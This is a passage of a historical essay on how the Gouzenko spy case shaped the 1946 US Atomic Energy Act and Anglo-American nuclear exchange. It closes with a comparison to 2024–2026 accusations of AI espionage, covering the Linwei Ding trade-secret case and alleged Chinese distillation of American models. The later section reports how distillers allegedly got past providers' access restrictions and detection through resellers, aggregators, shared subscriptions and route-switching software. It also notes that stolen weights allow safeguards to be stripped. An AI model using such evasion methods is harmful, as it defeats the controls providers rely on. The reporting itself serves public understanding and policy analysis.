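Existing cooperation continued after the arrest. Arneson writes that the 1948 arrangement still governed relations, that the United States still received most of the ore, and that exchange continued in the nine areas, though the Americans were more restrictive than Britain wished. Two months after the arrest, the *New York Journal-American* claimed that Truman and Acheson meant to revive the negotiations on a partnership. Its report, carried by a New Zealand newspaper available on Papers Past, said that the few senators who knew were amazed and that the two men had been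 warned Congress would never agree.

The British physicist Bruno Pontecorvo fled to the Soviet Union later in 1950, and the British diplomat Donald Maclean followed in May 1951. Congress nevertheless allowed a small exception to the Act that October, letting the commission exchange some information on reactors and on processing uranium, but not on the design of weapons. Canada benefited most because its reactor at Chalk River was useful to the American programme.

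### The changes of 1954 and 1958

Britain tested its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. The Act had failed to prevent this, and Britain now needed American information about hydrogen bombs rather than atomic ones. The United States tested its first full-scale fusion device that November. Churchill told the Commons in April 1954 that the Act had kept the facts about that explosion secret until recently.

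He described the remaining cooperation a week later. According to Hansard, the two countries exchanged information on civil atomic energy "over a limited field" and had no agreement on the design or production of weapons, but they helped each other study the effects of tests. The Americans had collected data at the British test in Australia and, also according to Hansard, a Royal Air Force aircraft flew near the American hydrogen explosion of 1 March 1954 some hours afterwards.

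Congress replaced the 1946 law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Eisenhower, now president, signed on 30 August. He wanted American companies to sell reactors abroad and had proposed sharing peaceful atomic technology with the world. The new law let the government exchange information on nuclear power with countries that signed an agreement and promised not to use it for weapons. It also ended the 1946 ban on industrial exchange, which was meant to last until international safeguards were in place and had continued for eight years without them. Hickenlooper, who had opposed the exchanges of 1948, was one of the law's sponsors.

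The 1954 Act allowed less cooperation on weapons. The government could tell allies about the size, weight and effects of American bombs so that they could plan their defences and train their forces. Britain could therefore find out whether an American bomb would fit in its aircraft, but the government still could not reveal how to design one or how the important parts worked.

Congress removed most of this barrier in an amendment that Eisenhower signed on 2 July 1958. The amendment allowed the government to share weapon designs with, and supply nuclear material to, an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed a mutual defence agreement the next day. The agreement restored and in some ways exceeded the wartime exchange.

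The immediate cause of the change in American law on nuclear cooperation was the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957. Soviet missiles now seemed likely to be able to reach American cities soon, and many Americans began to doubt that their country could stay ahead alone. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, flew to Washington within three weeks, and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. Both leaders also wanted to repair the alliance, because relations had been bitter a year earlier, when the United States forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt.

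Britain had more to offer by then. It exploded a hydrogen bomb of its own design in November 1957, a month after Sputnik, and a more powerful one in April 1958. American scientists could expect to learn something from their British colleagues, and American legislators could no longer claim that secrecy was keeping Britain from developing a hydrogen bomb. Britain had also agreed to host American missiles, which made it harder to argue that the two countries should plan for nuclear war together without discussing the weapons.

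Two developments had weakened the fear of leaks. In the early 1950s, partly under American pressure, Britain introduced positive vetting, in which investigators looked into the lives of people with access to the most sensitive secrets instead of only checking their names against existing files. More importantly, the Soviet Union had tested its own hydrogen bombs. A leak from Britain could still reveal a better design, but Moscow already had the basic knowledge that Congress had tried to protect in 1946.

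Canada had chosen not to build a bomb, so it did not qualify for the weapon designs. It continued to receive information on reactors and on the defence of North America. Fuchs was still in a British prison when the agreement with Britain took effect in August 1958, and was released the following June.

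## What historians have concluded about the spy case's influence, 1962 to now

The first full history of the 1946 law, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's *The New World*, appeared in 1962, four years after Congress began letting Britain have American weapon designs. It was the first volume of the US Atomic Energy Commission's own history. Later writers have had many more files, including those of British intelligence. They agree about most of what happened in 1946 but disagree about whether Congress would have passed much the same law if the public had never heard of Gouzenko.

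### From the official history to the archives

Hewlett was the commission's chief historian and worked from its classified files. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's review of *The New World, 1939–1946* (1962) says the commission cooperated fully and set "no other restrictions than those imposed by national security". But The President and the Bomb, an online bibliography, calls Hewlett's volumes a "first draft" and notes that, by his own account, commission officials could change them. This power probably did little harm to the chapters on Congress, since much of the legislative record was already public.

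The British files on Gouzenko were still closed in 1962, so Hewlett and Anderson could trace the bill more easily than the leak. In his 1980 study for Congress, Hewlett concluded that the news strengthened the senators' existing preference for secrecy. The protest that Vandenberg and others made to Truman in December 1945 partly supports him, but it concerned what Byrnes might tell Moscow and did not mention what an American physicist might publish.

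Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980), a history of the American atomic monopoly, gave more weight to the belief that the bomb depended on one great secret. Herken argued that officials overestimated how long secrecy could protect the monopoly. Anyone who believed in such a secret would expect other countries to steal it, and the Canadian case seemed to show the Soviet Union doing so. On this reading, the news reinforced a mistake that many senators were already making, early enough to affect the bill.

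Amy Knight's *How the Cold War Began* (2005) and Molinaro's 2017 article of nearly the same name make a much larger claim, as their titles suggest. Molinaro writes that the affair "effectively silenced the political left in all countries". His best evidence comes from Canada, where the *Toronto Star* at first avoided the spy story and appealed for calm, but eventually stopped defending the Russians and stopped calling for nuclear secrets to be shared. He concedes that opinion in the United States had begun to turn against Moscow before the leak.

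"Silenced" is too strong a word for what happened in Washington. A month after the first headlines, Henry Wallace and the scientists' allies were campaigning loudly against Vandenberg's military board, and they forced him to accept a weaker one. Molinaro's article does not discuss the McMahon bill, so it is little help in judging how the affair affected the bill. *Cold War launched*, an essay on the Canadian Mysteries history website, makes a more modest claim that is easier to accept, that Gouzenko gave people who already distrusted Moscow some facts to support their view.

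Wilson (2021) makes the boldest claim about the law itself. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data* (2021), Wilson writes that the Restricted Data category "might never have existed" if Groves had not leaked the spy case while Congress was working on the bill. Wellerstein was milder in 2013, when he told a blog reader who asked how the bill had changed so much that the spy scare made McMahon and his colleagues "change their tune a bit".

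Changing a tune a bit is much less than creating a legal category that would not otherwise exist. Wilson's sentence also makes separate claims about who leaked the story and what effect it had. It is doubtful that Groves was the source for the first broadcast, but the publicity could have changed the bill regardless of who was behind it.

### What the polls measured

If Americans already firmly opposed sharing atomic secrets, the spy case had less influence. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) collects survey results released in the last months of 1945, before the public knew about Gouzenko. The table compares the most relevant ones with two surveys from after the scandal. The 1945 dates are release dates, and the interviews took place somewhat earlier.

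| Date | Pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Gallup | Should the UN Security Council control the secret of making atomic bombs, or should the United States "keep this secret to itself"? | Keep it 73%, UN control 14%, no opinion 13% |
| 27 October 1945 | Gallup | The same | Keep it 71%, UN control 17%, no opinion 12% |
| 24 November 1945 | National Opinion Research Center | For its defence, should the country rely more on making better atomic bombs than others, or on the world organisation's ability to prevent their use? | Better bombs 43%, world organisation 48%, undecided 9% |
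| 5 December 1945 | Canadian Institute of Public Opinion | Should Britain, Canada and the United States offer to join a world government with Russia and give it all the bomb's secrets, or try to keep them? | Keep them 58%, give them 32%, undecided 10% |
| 15–24 March 1946 | Gallup | Do you approve of Russia's conduct towards other countries? | Disapprove 71%, approve 7%, undecided 22% |
| June and August 1946 | Social Science Research Council study | Should the UN control the bomb? | Opposed by an overwhelming majority of those asked |

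Five months before Americans read about Soviet spies, nearly three-quarters of them already wanted to keep the atomic bomb secret. But in the October release, 65 per cent thought other nations would develop atomic bombs anyway, and only 22 per cent thought the United States could keep the secret to itself.

In November, slightly more people preferred to rely on the world organisation than on better American bombs. This result can be reconciled with Gallup's because the questions were different. Gallup had asked about handing over a secret, while the National Opinion Research Center asked about preventing anyone from using the weapon. An American could want the United Nations to police every country's bombs and still want the United States to keep the secret of how to make them. Support for sharing varied with which part of the bargain the pollster mentioned.

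Eberhart (1947), reporting on the last surveys in the table, found much the same pattern after the scandal. A third of the people interviewed could not say what the United Nations was for. Most of the rest, when asked about giving it control of the bomb, took this to mean giving the secret to foreign countries. Many who opposed the idea had just said that other countries would soon be able to make the bomb themselves. In May 1946, according to a Gallup figure in Time, 61 per cent of Americans wanted their country to keep making atomic bombs.

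These surveys can't show how much opinion changed between the autumn and the summer, because the pollsters did not repeat the autumn question. They do show that the spy case did not create the opposition to international sharing, which was already so widespread that it had little room to grow.

The polls are less informative about how strongly people felt. A senator can ignore a large majority that does not care much, and Americans had other worries. In October 1945, when Gallup asked for the most important problem of the coming year, 42 per cent said jobs, 32 per cent said strikes, and 2 per cent said controlling the atomic bomb. A spy scandal might have made people care enough to vote against a senator who disagreed with them. But in the summer of 1946, half of Eberhart's respondents said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and many were content to leave it to the government.

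Members of Congress seem to have opposed sharing the secret even more than voters did. According to a later account in the magazine Swing (1946), about 90 per cent of them were against any plan to share it by early October 1945. That figure is hearsay, but it fits what individual members were writing. Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee, president pro tempore of the Senate, told Truman on 27 September that giving the formula away would invite other countries to prepare for another world war. McKellar (1945) objected to giving it "to any other nation" and made no exception for Britain.

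Although the polls are good evidence of public opinion on sharing with Moscow, they are poor evidence of opinion on the secrecy clause. None of the pollsters asked whether American physicists should be free to publish basic research, which was the main subject of McMahon's section on information.

### The other events of early 1946

The spy story broke during what were then the worst two months in Soviet-American relations. Historians explaining why the bill became stricter in April can therefore point to several possible causes from the preceding weeks.

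| Date in 1946 | Outside Congress | In Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | | The Senate committee opens hearings on the McMahon bill |
| 3 February | Drew Pearson reports a Soviet spy ring in Canada | |
| 9 February | Stalin gives an election speech in Moscow | |
| 15 February | Canadian police detain the suspects | |
| 22 February | George Kennan sends his long telegram from Moscow | |
| 27 February | | Vandenberg asks the Senate what Russia is up to |
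| 2 March | Soviet troops stay in Iran past the agreed deadline | |
| 4 March | London police arrest Nunn May | |
| 5 March | Churchill speaks at Fulton, Missouri | |
| 12 March | | The committee adopts Vandenberg's military board |
| 20 March | | Hickenlooper reads out Groves's letter about Nunn May |
| Late March | The Security Council takes up Iran, and Moscow says its troops will leave | |
| Early April | | Vandenberg accepts a weaker board, and the hearings end |
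| Mid-April | | The committee finishes rewriting the information section |
| 1 June | | The Senate passes the bill |

Stalin blamed the two world wars on capitalism and called for a huge increase in Soviet industrial production. He also said that Soviet scientists, with proper help, would overtake foreign science. American readers could easily take that as a reference to the bomb, and it gave them a reason other than spying to worry about Soviet physics.

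Kennan, a diplomat at the American embassy, argued in a secret telegram that Soviet leaders saw themselves as permanently in conflict with the West and would respond only to strong resistance. The telegram could have influenced officials, and perhaps senators who talked to them, but because it was secret, it can't explain newspaper editorials or polls.

The most public quarrel was over Iran. Soviet troops had occupied the north of the country during the war and were due to leave by 2 March, but they stayed. Then Churchill, no longer prime minister, said at Fulton that an "iron curtain" had come down across Europe. He proposed a "fraternal association" between Britain and the United States, and said it would be wrong to entrust the secret of the bomb to the United Nations while that organisation was so young.

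Gallup's *Public Favors Firm Tone With Russia, No Appeasement, National Poll Finds* (1946) attributed the public's anger to Iran and did not mention the spy case. Half the voters in the March survey wanted the government to be firm, cut off aid or break off relations. The National Opinion Research Center's *The Climate of Opinion in the United States and Other Countries* (1947) likewise dated one low point in American confidence in Soviet cooperation to the spring of 1946, "when the Iran situation was most tense".

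This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the Iran crisis mattered more to ordinary voters than the Ottawa spy case. Gallup had asked people whether they disapproved of Soviet policy, but not why. Both organisations attributed the public mood to the biggest news story at the time, and a historian who credits Gouzenko with the April redraft reasons the same way.

Vandenberg's speech of 27 February is better evidence because he was rewriting the bill. He listed places where people were asking what Russia was up to, including Manchuria, Iran, Poland and the Balkans. Canada's capital came about two-thirds of the way through the list. Vandenberg evidently saw the spy case as one of many signs of Soviet hostility, so it is hard to say how he would have acted without it.

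### The secrecy clause

If the spy case was decisive, the committee's new text should address the weaknesses the case exposed. Gouzenko's papers had revealed agents the GRU recruited through study groups and a foreign physicist the Army had admitted to its Chicago laboratory on another government's word. The definition of Restricted Data does little about either problem. It makes a whole subject secret, whoever holds the information, and it most burdens scientists who want to talk or publish, the people the War Department had been complaining about.

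The spy case is a much more plausible influence on the provisions for FBI investigations and the death penalty than on the Restricted Data clause. The House added those two provisions after the Senate had passed the clause. Even so, the connection is mostly inferred, because the members who debated the bill on 17 July said very little about Canada. They may have thought the lesson too obvious to state, or they may have been thinking of Oak Ridge.

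If Congress would have tightened the bill even without the spy case, the committee should have been moving towards strict secrecy before February. Nobody can check this properly, because the hearings had begun less than two weeks before Pearson's first broadcast. The surviving evidence from before then shows distrust of Moscow, but a senator could distrust Moscow and still let Americans publish basic science. Truman, Attlee and King had taken roughly that position in their November declaration.

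Groves and Patterson provide better evidence for this explanation. Groves had complained about the bill before the scandal, and the gaps that Patterson found in the Espionage Act had nothing to do with Soviet agents. The committee also knew about the laboratories' strict wartime rule.

The quarrels over Iran and eastern Europe gave senators another reason to fear a Soviet bomb, which could explain a harsher mood but not why the Act made information secret by default. A senator alarmed by Soviet troops in Iran could have asked for longer prison sentences or more plutonium instead.

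Britain had the only atomic spy in the case and sent him to prison. Yet Wellerstein notes that British atomic information simply falls under the Official Secrets Act, though he says he has not studied other countries' laws in detail. If he is right about Britain, a spy scandal does not by itself lead a country to create a special legal category for atomic data. Britain already had a severe general law, while American prosecutors had the Espionage Act, with its awkward requirements about intent. That gap in American law helps explain why Congress wrote a new statute, and the scandal may help explain why it was so broad.

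The order of events doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Everything in the timeline from 3 February to 20 March happened before the committee finished its work, so any of it could have been a cause. Committees also normally revise a bill after hearing witnesses, so April would have been the natural month for changes even if nothing unusual had happened that winter.

It is likely that the committee would have strengthened McMahon's section anyway, and that the spy case led the committee to go further with less resistance. The case put supporters of free publication on the defensive when many of them were already tired and busy fighting the military board. This account is closer to Hewlett's view than to Wilson's, although Wellerstein's phrase, "a bit", fits it quite well.

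### The end of exchange with Britain

Nunn May was British, so one might expect the spy case to have done its greatest damage to atomic cooperation between Britain and the United States. Four days after Gouzenko defected, Malcolm MacDonald warned London, in a telegram quoted by Molinaro, that the British government would be "liable to certain criticism" from the Americans. If the case had been decisive, information would have flowed until February 1946 and then stopped, with American officials citing security.

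The spy case came too late to explain the main American decision to stop sharing atomic information with Britain, since the sharing had stopped at the end of the war. The case may have contributed to the final deadlock, which came two months after the arrests. The Americans gave other reasons that spring for not resuming the exchange, though they could have avoided mentioning Nunn May out of politeness.

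Molinaro concludes that British officials succeeded in directing attention towards Soviet spying in general, and that relations with the United States were not harmed. Atomic relations did suffer. By April, Attlee was protesting to Truman, and a senator had read out a letter from Groves about a British physicist who knew too much. Molinaro is right that the scandal did not cause an open breach, but there was little atomic exchange left for it to damage.

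Opposition in Congress explains why the cut-off became law. The senators did not know what Roosevelt had promised Churchill, and the public was not inclined to be generous to Britain. According to Jackson, a Gallup poll in October 1945 found that 27 per cent approved of a proposed loan to Britain, 60 per cent disapproved and 13 per cent were undecided, the same figures as for a proposed loan to the Soviet Union. Lending money is different from sharing a reactor design, but these figures do not suggest that Americans saw Britain as a partner with special claims.

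Events in Iran and eastern Europe cannot explain why the exchange ended in 1946, though similar fears later helped to revive it. The quarrel with Moscow should have helped the British, because a government that expects trouble from one great power usually looks for friends. Churchill made that argument at Fulton. Gallup found that 68 per cent of voters had heard of his proposal, and that 18 per cent of all voters approved of it and 40 per cent disapproved. Some opponents thought that Britain already depended on the United States too much.

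The spy case could have decided one question that affected Britain. In July 1946 the House removed the Senate's provision for sharing industrial information by only five votes, so the provision would have survived if three members of the majority had voted the other way. The spy case could have changed that many votes, but so could the Iran crisis, the British loan, a persuasive colleague or almost any other influence. No record shows which one was decisive.

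### The refusal to share with Moscow

Truman had announced the basic policy four weeks before Gouzenko defected. In a radio address on 9 August 1945 he called the bomb "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world" and said that the governments holding the secret would not reveal it until they had found a way to control the weapon.

That date matters because much of the other early evidence comes from after 12 September 1945, when the White House learned about the spies. Truman already knew about them when he said in October that he would not give away American engineering know-how. Historians therefore have only a few weeks of evidence for what he thought before he learned of the Gouzenko case.

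Truman's contemporaries gave other reasons for his caution. *Atomic Bomb Secret*, a press report from September 1945, said people believed Truman thought he could fairly withhold the bomb because Stalin had hidden Soviet rocket guns and tanks from his allies during the war. Time's *Heads Up*, on Truman's October message to Congress, described American opinion as loudly opposed to surrendering the lead. It presented his statement that the theory behind the bomb was already widely known as his most important point. If so, the argument about whether to give the Russians a secret was partly about knowledge that was no longer secret.

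Washington made much the same conditional offer to share atomic information before and after the spy scandal broke in February. The November declaration, the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March and Baruch's plan in June all offered information in return for working safeguards. If the case had turned the government against sharing, one would expect it to have withdrawn the offer afterwards.

Opinion in Congress and among voters fits this record far better, since both had firmly opposed giving away the bomb's secrets without conditions from the start. The crises of early 1946 made those conditions look wiser and a bargain less likely. Many people told Eberhart's interviewers that their wish to keep the bomb secret was linked to their distrust of Russia. By the summer they had many reasons for that distrust besides the spy ring in Ottawa.

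### If the case had stayed secret

Wilson's claim raises the question of what would have happened if nobody had talked to Pearson. The case might well have become public anyway. Canada already had American and British consent and a plan for a royal commission, and King had hesitated for months without ever ruling out action. Without the leak, the detentions might have happened in March or May instead of February.

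If the spy scandal had reached the newspapers nine or ten weeks later, the committee would have finished rewriting the information section in mid-April without it. The committee would still have had Iran, Stalin's speech, Churchill's speech at Fulton and Patterson's complaints to consider.

The committee had sources other than newspapers, however. Groves had known about Nunn May since the previous autumn, and McMahon could call him to a closed session at any time. If Groves wanted to use the case against the bill, he could have described it privately to the eleven senators drafting the law, though this would not have created public pressure.

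The committee also had other ways to tighten the bill. It could have amended the Espionage Act to cover careless disclosure, or let the commission write its own security rules, as the May-Johnson bill had proposed. According to Wilson, Oppenheimer favoured controlling nuclear materials more than the knowledge in documents, which would have suited McMahon's original text. The Restricted Data clause was the last of several drafts, and if that spring had been calmer, the senators might easily have chosen a different one. Wilson may therefore be right about the Restricted Data category, even though some stricter form of atomic secrecy was likely.

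A more open law would not have been safe for long either. By February 1950 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and Fuchs had confessed to a much more damaging betrayal than Nunn May's. If Congress had left basic atomic science open in 1946, it would then have had to decide whether to keep it open.

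## AI espionage cases and international cooperation, 2024 to December 2026

Since March 2024 the US government has accused a Google engineer, and then six Chinese companies, of taking American AI technology. Meanwhile, Congress is considering how to regulate the most capable AI systems, and the US and Chinese governments are discussing holding talks about them. The situation fairly closely resembles the spring of 1946, but American officials use "theft" for several different activities, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

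### Weights, trade secrets and distillation

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, which a company keeps in computer files. A thief who copied the files could run the model without paying to train it and could remove its safeguards, though running a large model would still take many expensive chips. Such copying is possible, as a leak showed in March 2023, when someone posted online the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta was giving only to approved researchers. But none of the cases below includes public proof that a foreign government has copied the weights of a leading American model.

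An insider can instead take documents about how a company builds its models, such as chip designs or the software that runs a data centre. The recipient still has to obtain chips, gather data and train a model, but the documents may save time and prevent mistakes. Nunn May said he lent Montreal reports to the GRU, and these would have helped Soviet engineers in much the same way.

Distillation requires only the access a customer has. A developer sends a strong model many questions, discards the bad answers, and trains another model to imitate the rest. The second model acquires some of the first model's abilities, although its developer never sees the first model's weights. Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful because they show how to work through a problem.

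Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that every AI laboratory uses distillation and that American companies distil their own models. He objects to what he calls systematic fraud, by which Chinese companies obtain answers that American companies do not want to sell them. The dispute is therefore about how Chinese companies obtained the answers, how many they obtained, and how much the answers helped them.

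A court has found that insider theft took place. American agencies and companies say Chinese firms have distilled American models on a very large scale, but no court has tested the September 2026 allegations described below.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's description does not mention model weights.

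While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology. He moved the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025 to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers told the jury that he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work, and that many engineers in Silicon Valley plan a company before leaving their employer. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone. The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026, and the Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic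 espionage involving AI.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict. He ruled that the government had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft.

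The jury had heard that Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, saying he planned to help China match the international level of computing power. But he applied in late 2023, months after most of the copying. The timing may have weakened the application as evidence, since Business Today (2026) reports that the judge was concerned with what Ding knew or intended "during the relevant period". The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* also notes that prosecutors had tied him to Chinese technology companies, which are distinct from the Chinese state.

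On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today gives it as $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

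### The first accusations over distillation, and the hearings

In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax were distilling the GPT and Claude models on a large scale. The White House made the same charge in a memo on 23 April, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said distillation let foreign companies release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. President Donald Trump was due in Beijing the following month.

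A day later the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments and sent a separate message for Beijing, according to a cable seen by Reuters. GMA Network reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "baseless allegations". Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, welcomed the American plan but doubted that it would frighten China's laboratories.

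At a hearing of the House Select Committee on China on 25 June, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that China had combined hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment in a campaign to obtain Western technology (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with these efforts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

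Some witnesses and lawmakers at the June hearing accepted that the government had to prevent espionage, but argued that broad suspicion of students and researchers of Chinese descent would make the United States less secure. John Yang, who heads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked Congress to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". In 2022 the Justice Department had ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, after similar complaints that it treated such researchers as suspects.

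Ding's case supports Yang's approach more than a broad one. Google noticed that files had left its network, and the convictions that survived rest on what Ding took. In 1946, by contrast, Ernie Adamson treated opinions and letters at Oak Ridge as a danger without identifying any leaked secret.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Five days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". He said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, presumably meaning telltale patterns in what the models write. Such patterns could show that a model was trained on Claude's text, but they would not prove how its developer got that text, since people have posted a great deal of it on the web.

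Kratsios made a more specific charge the next day, saying that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. Beijing first replied directly on 27 July, in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry said that there was no evidence for the accusation and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also said that Chinese models had appeared too soon after the leading American ones to have depended on them.

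The argument about timing somewhat weakens the claim that a Chinese company simply copied an entire model. It is less effective against the claim that the company used distillation in the last stage of training, when a developer adjusts a model it has already built, because that work can be done in weeks.

Some American companies did not side with their government. The ministry cited nearly 200 startups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-weight models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that American firms should "absolutely" use Chinese models that were cheaper than American ones. Fedasiuk thought some officials were exaggerating how much distillation could explain. He attributed the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, mainly to a change in how the company trained it. He thought stopping distillation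 would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

### The September advisory

On 8 September the American security agencies NSA and CISA, together with the FBI, published a far more detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of words, from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

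The agencies also explained how the companies got around American restrictions on customers' locations. Middlemen known as "transfer stations" resell access, which hides where a request comes from. Other requests pass through services that offer many companies' models and conceal details about the user. When an American company blocks one route, software switches to another. The agencies said the Chinese companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

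They advised American companies to look for such patterns and share their findings. They also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the text less useful for training. This could work, but an honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why.

The agencies' boldest claim was that distillation is the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models, but the quantities they gave are not enough to confirm or refute it. Ten billion tokens of American text would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek reported training its V3 model. But a small amount of good material can have a large effect late in training, especially on reasoning and programming.

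The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek had first released both by January 2025, before most of the dozen existed. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek could not have used all the listed models to train the original R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant later versions. Their list for Moonshot is also puzzling because it includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

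They were also cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government ordered it. Gouzenko's papers included telegrams in which the GRU's director told Zabotin what to obtain, but nothing comparable about the six companies is public.

### The Chinese replies

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), calling distillation a neutral and common method and saying that the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". The ministry accused the US government of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' profits and to support unfair terms in their user agreements, such as geographic restrictions. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

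Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP.

The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the foreign ministry did not dispute the details, such as the shared subscriptions or the models each company was said to have used. Its silence on these points makes the denial less convincing. But most of the records that could confirm the charges belong to American companies, which compete with the accused. The article also notes that distillation is not obviously illegal, and that American laboratories face many lawsuits over training on other people's work without a licence.

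The ministry's complaint about double standards is only partly fair. A company that distils an open-weight Chinese model uses something its developer chose to give away, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI restrict who may use their models and for what. The ministry's argument is stronger on distillation as a technique, which Fedasiuk also thinks the United States should not try to punish.

### The House report and the measures that followed

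On 20 November two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on the CCP and Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of an investigation they had begun in April. The investigation examined where the Chinese models in American products came from and whether the makers of those models had distilled American ones, according to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

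The chairmen concluded in the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. They also found that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models. They warned of growing dependence on China and said that some models had dangerous abilities. According to an American developer, a new model from Zhipu, which runs Z.AI, could write complete cyberattack programs about as well as an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

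The chairmen compared Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Congress heard warnings about Huawei's equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen thought AI models would be harder to remove, since anyone can download, alter and rename them. They recommended building American alternatives, tracking where Chinese models are in use, and penalising companies that illicitly extract American capabilities. The report's recommendations do not change the law.

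The most concrete penalty so far came from Ding's case. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a startup programme that had funded Zhisuan) and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The law behind the sanctions, signed in January 2023, covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from serious theft of trade secrets. Unlike the espionage charges, it does not require a link to the Chinese government. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" in reply.

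| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | White House memo on distillation | A policy statement, with a commitment to share intelligence with American laboratories |
| 24 April | State Department cable | An instruction to diplomats, with a separate message for Beijing |
| 21 July | Bessent's threat of sanctions over distillation | The October sanctions did not include any of the six companies named in September |
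| 8 September | Advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI | Advice to companies, with no penalties |
| 19 October | Sanctions on five entities connected with Ding | Imposed |
| 20 November | House chairmen's report | Recommendations only |
| By 4 December | Three major bills on frontier AI | Proposed, none of them law |

*The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer (2026), covers the three bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The bills came after the spying accusations, but they mainly address the danger of the models themselves, so they are weak evidence that the accusations led to new law.

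### Talks, research and the Manchester Compact

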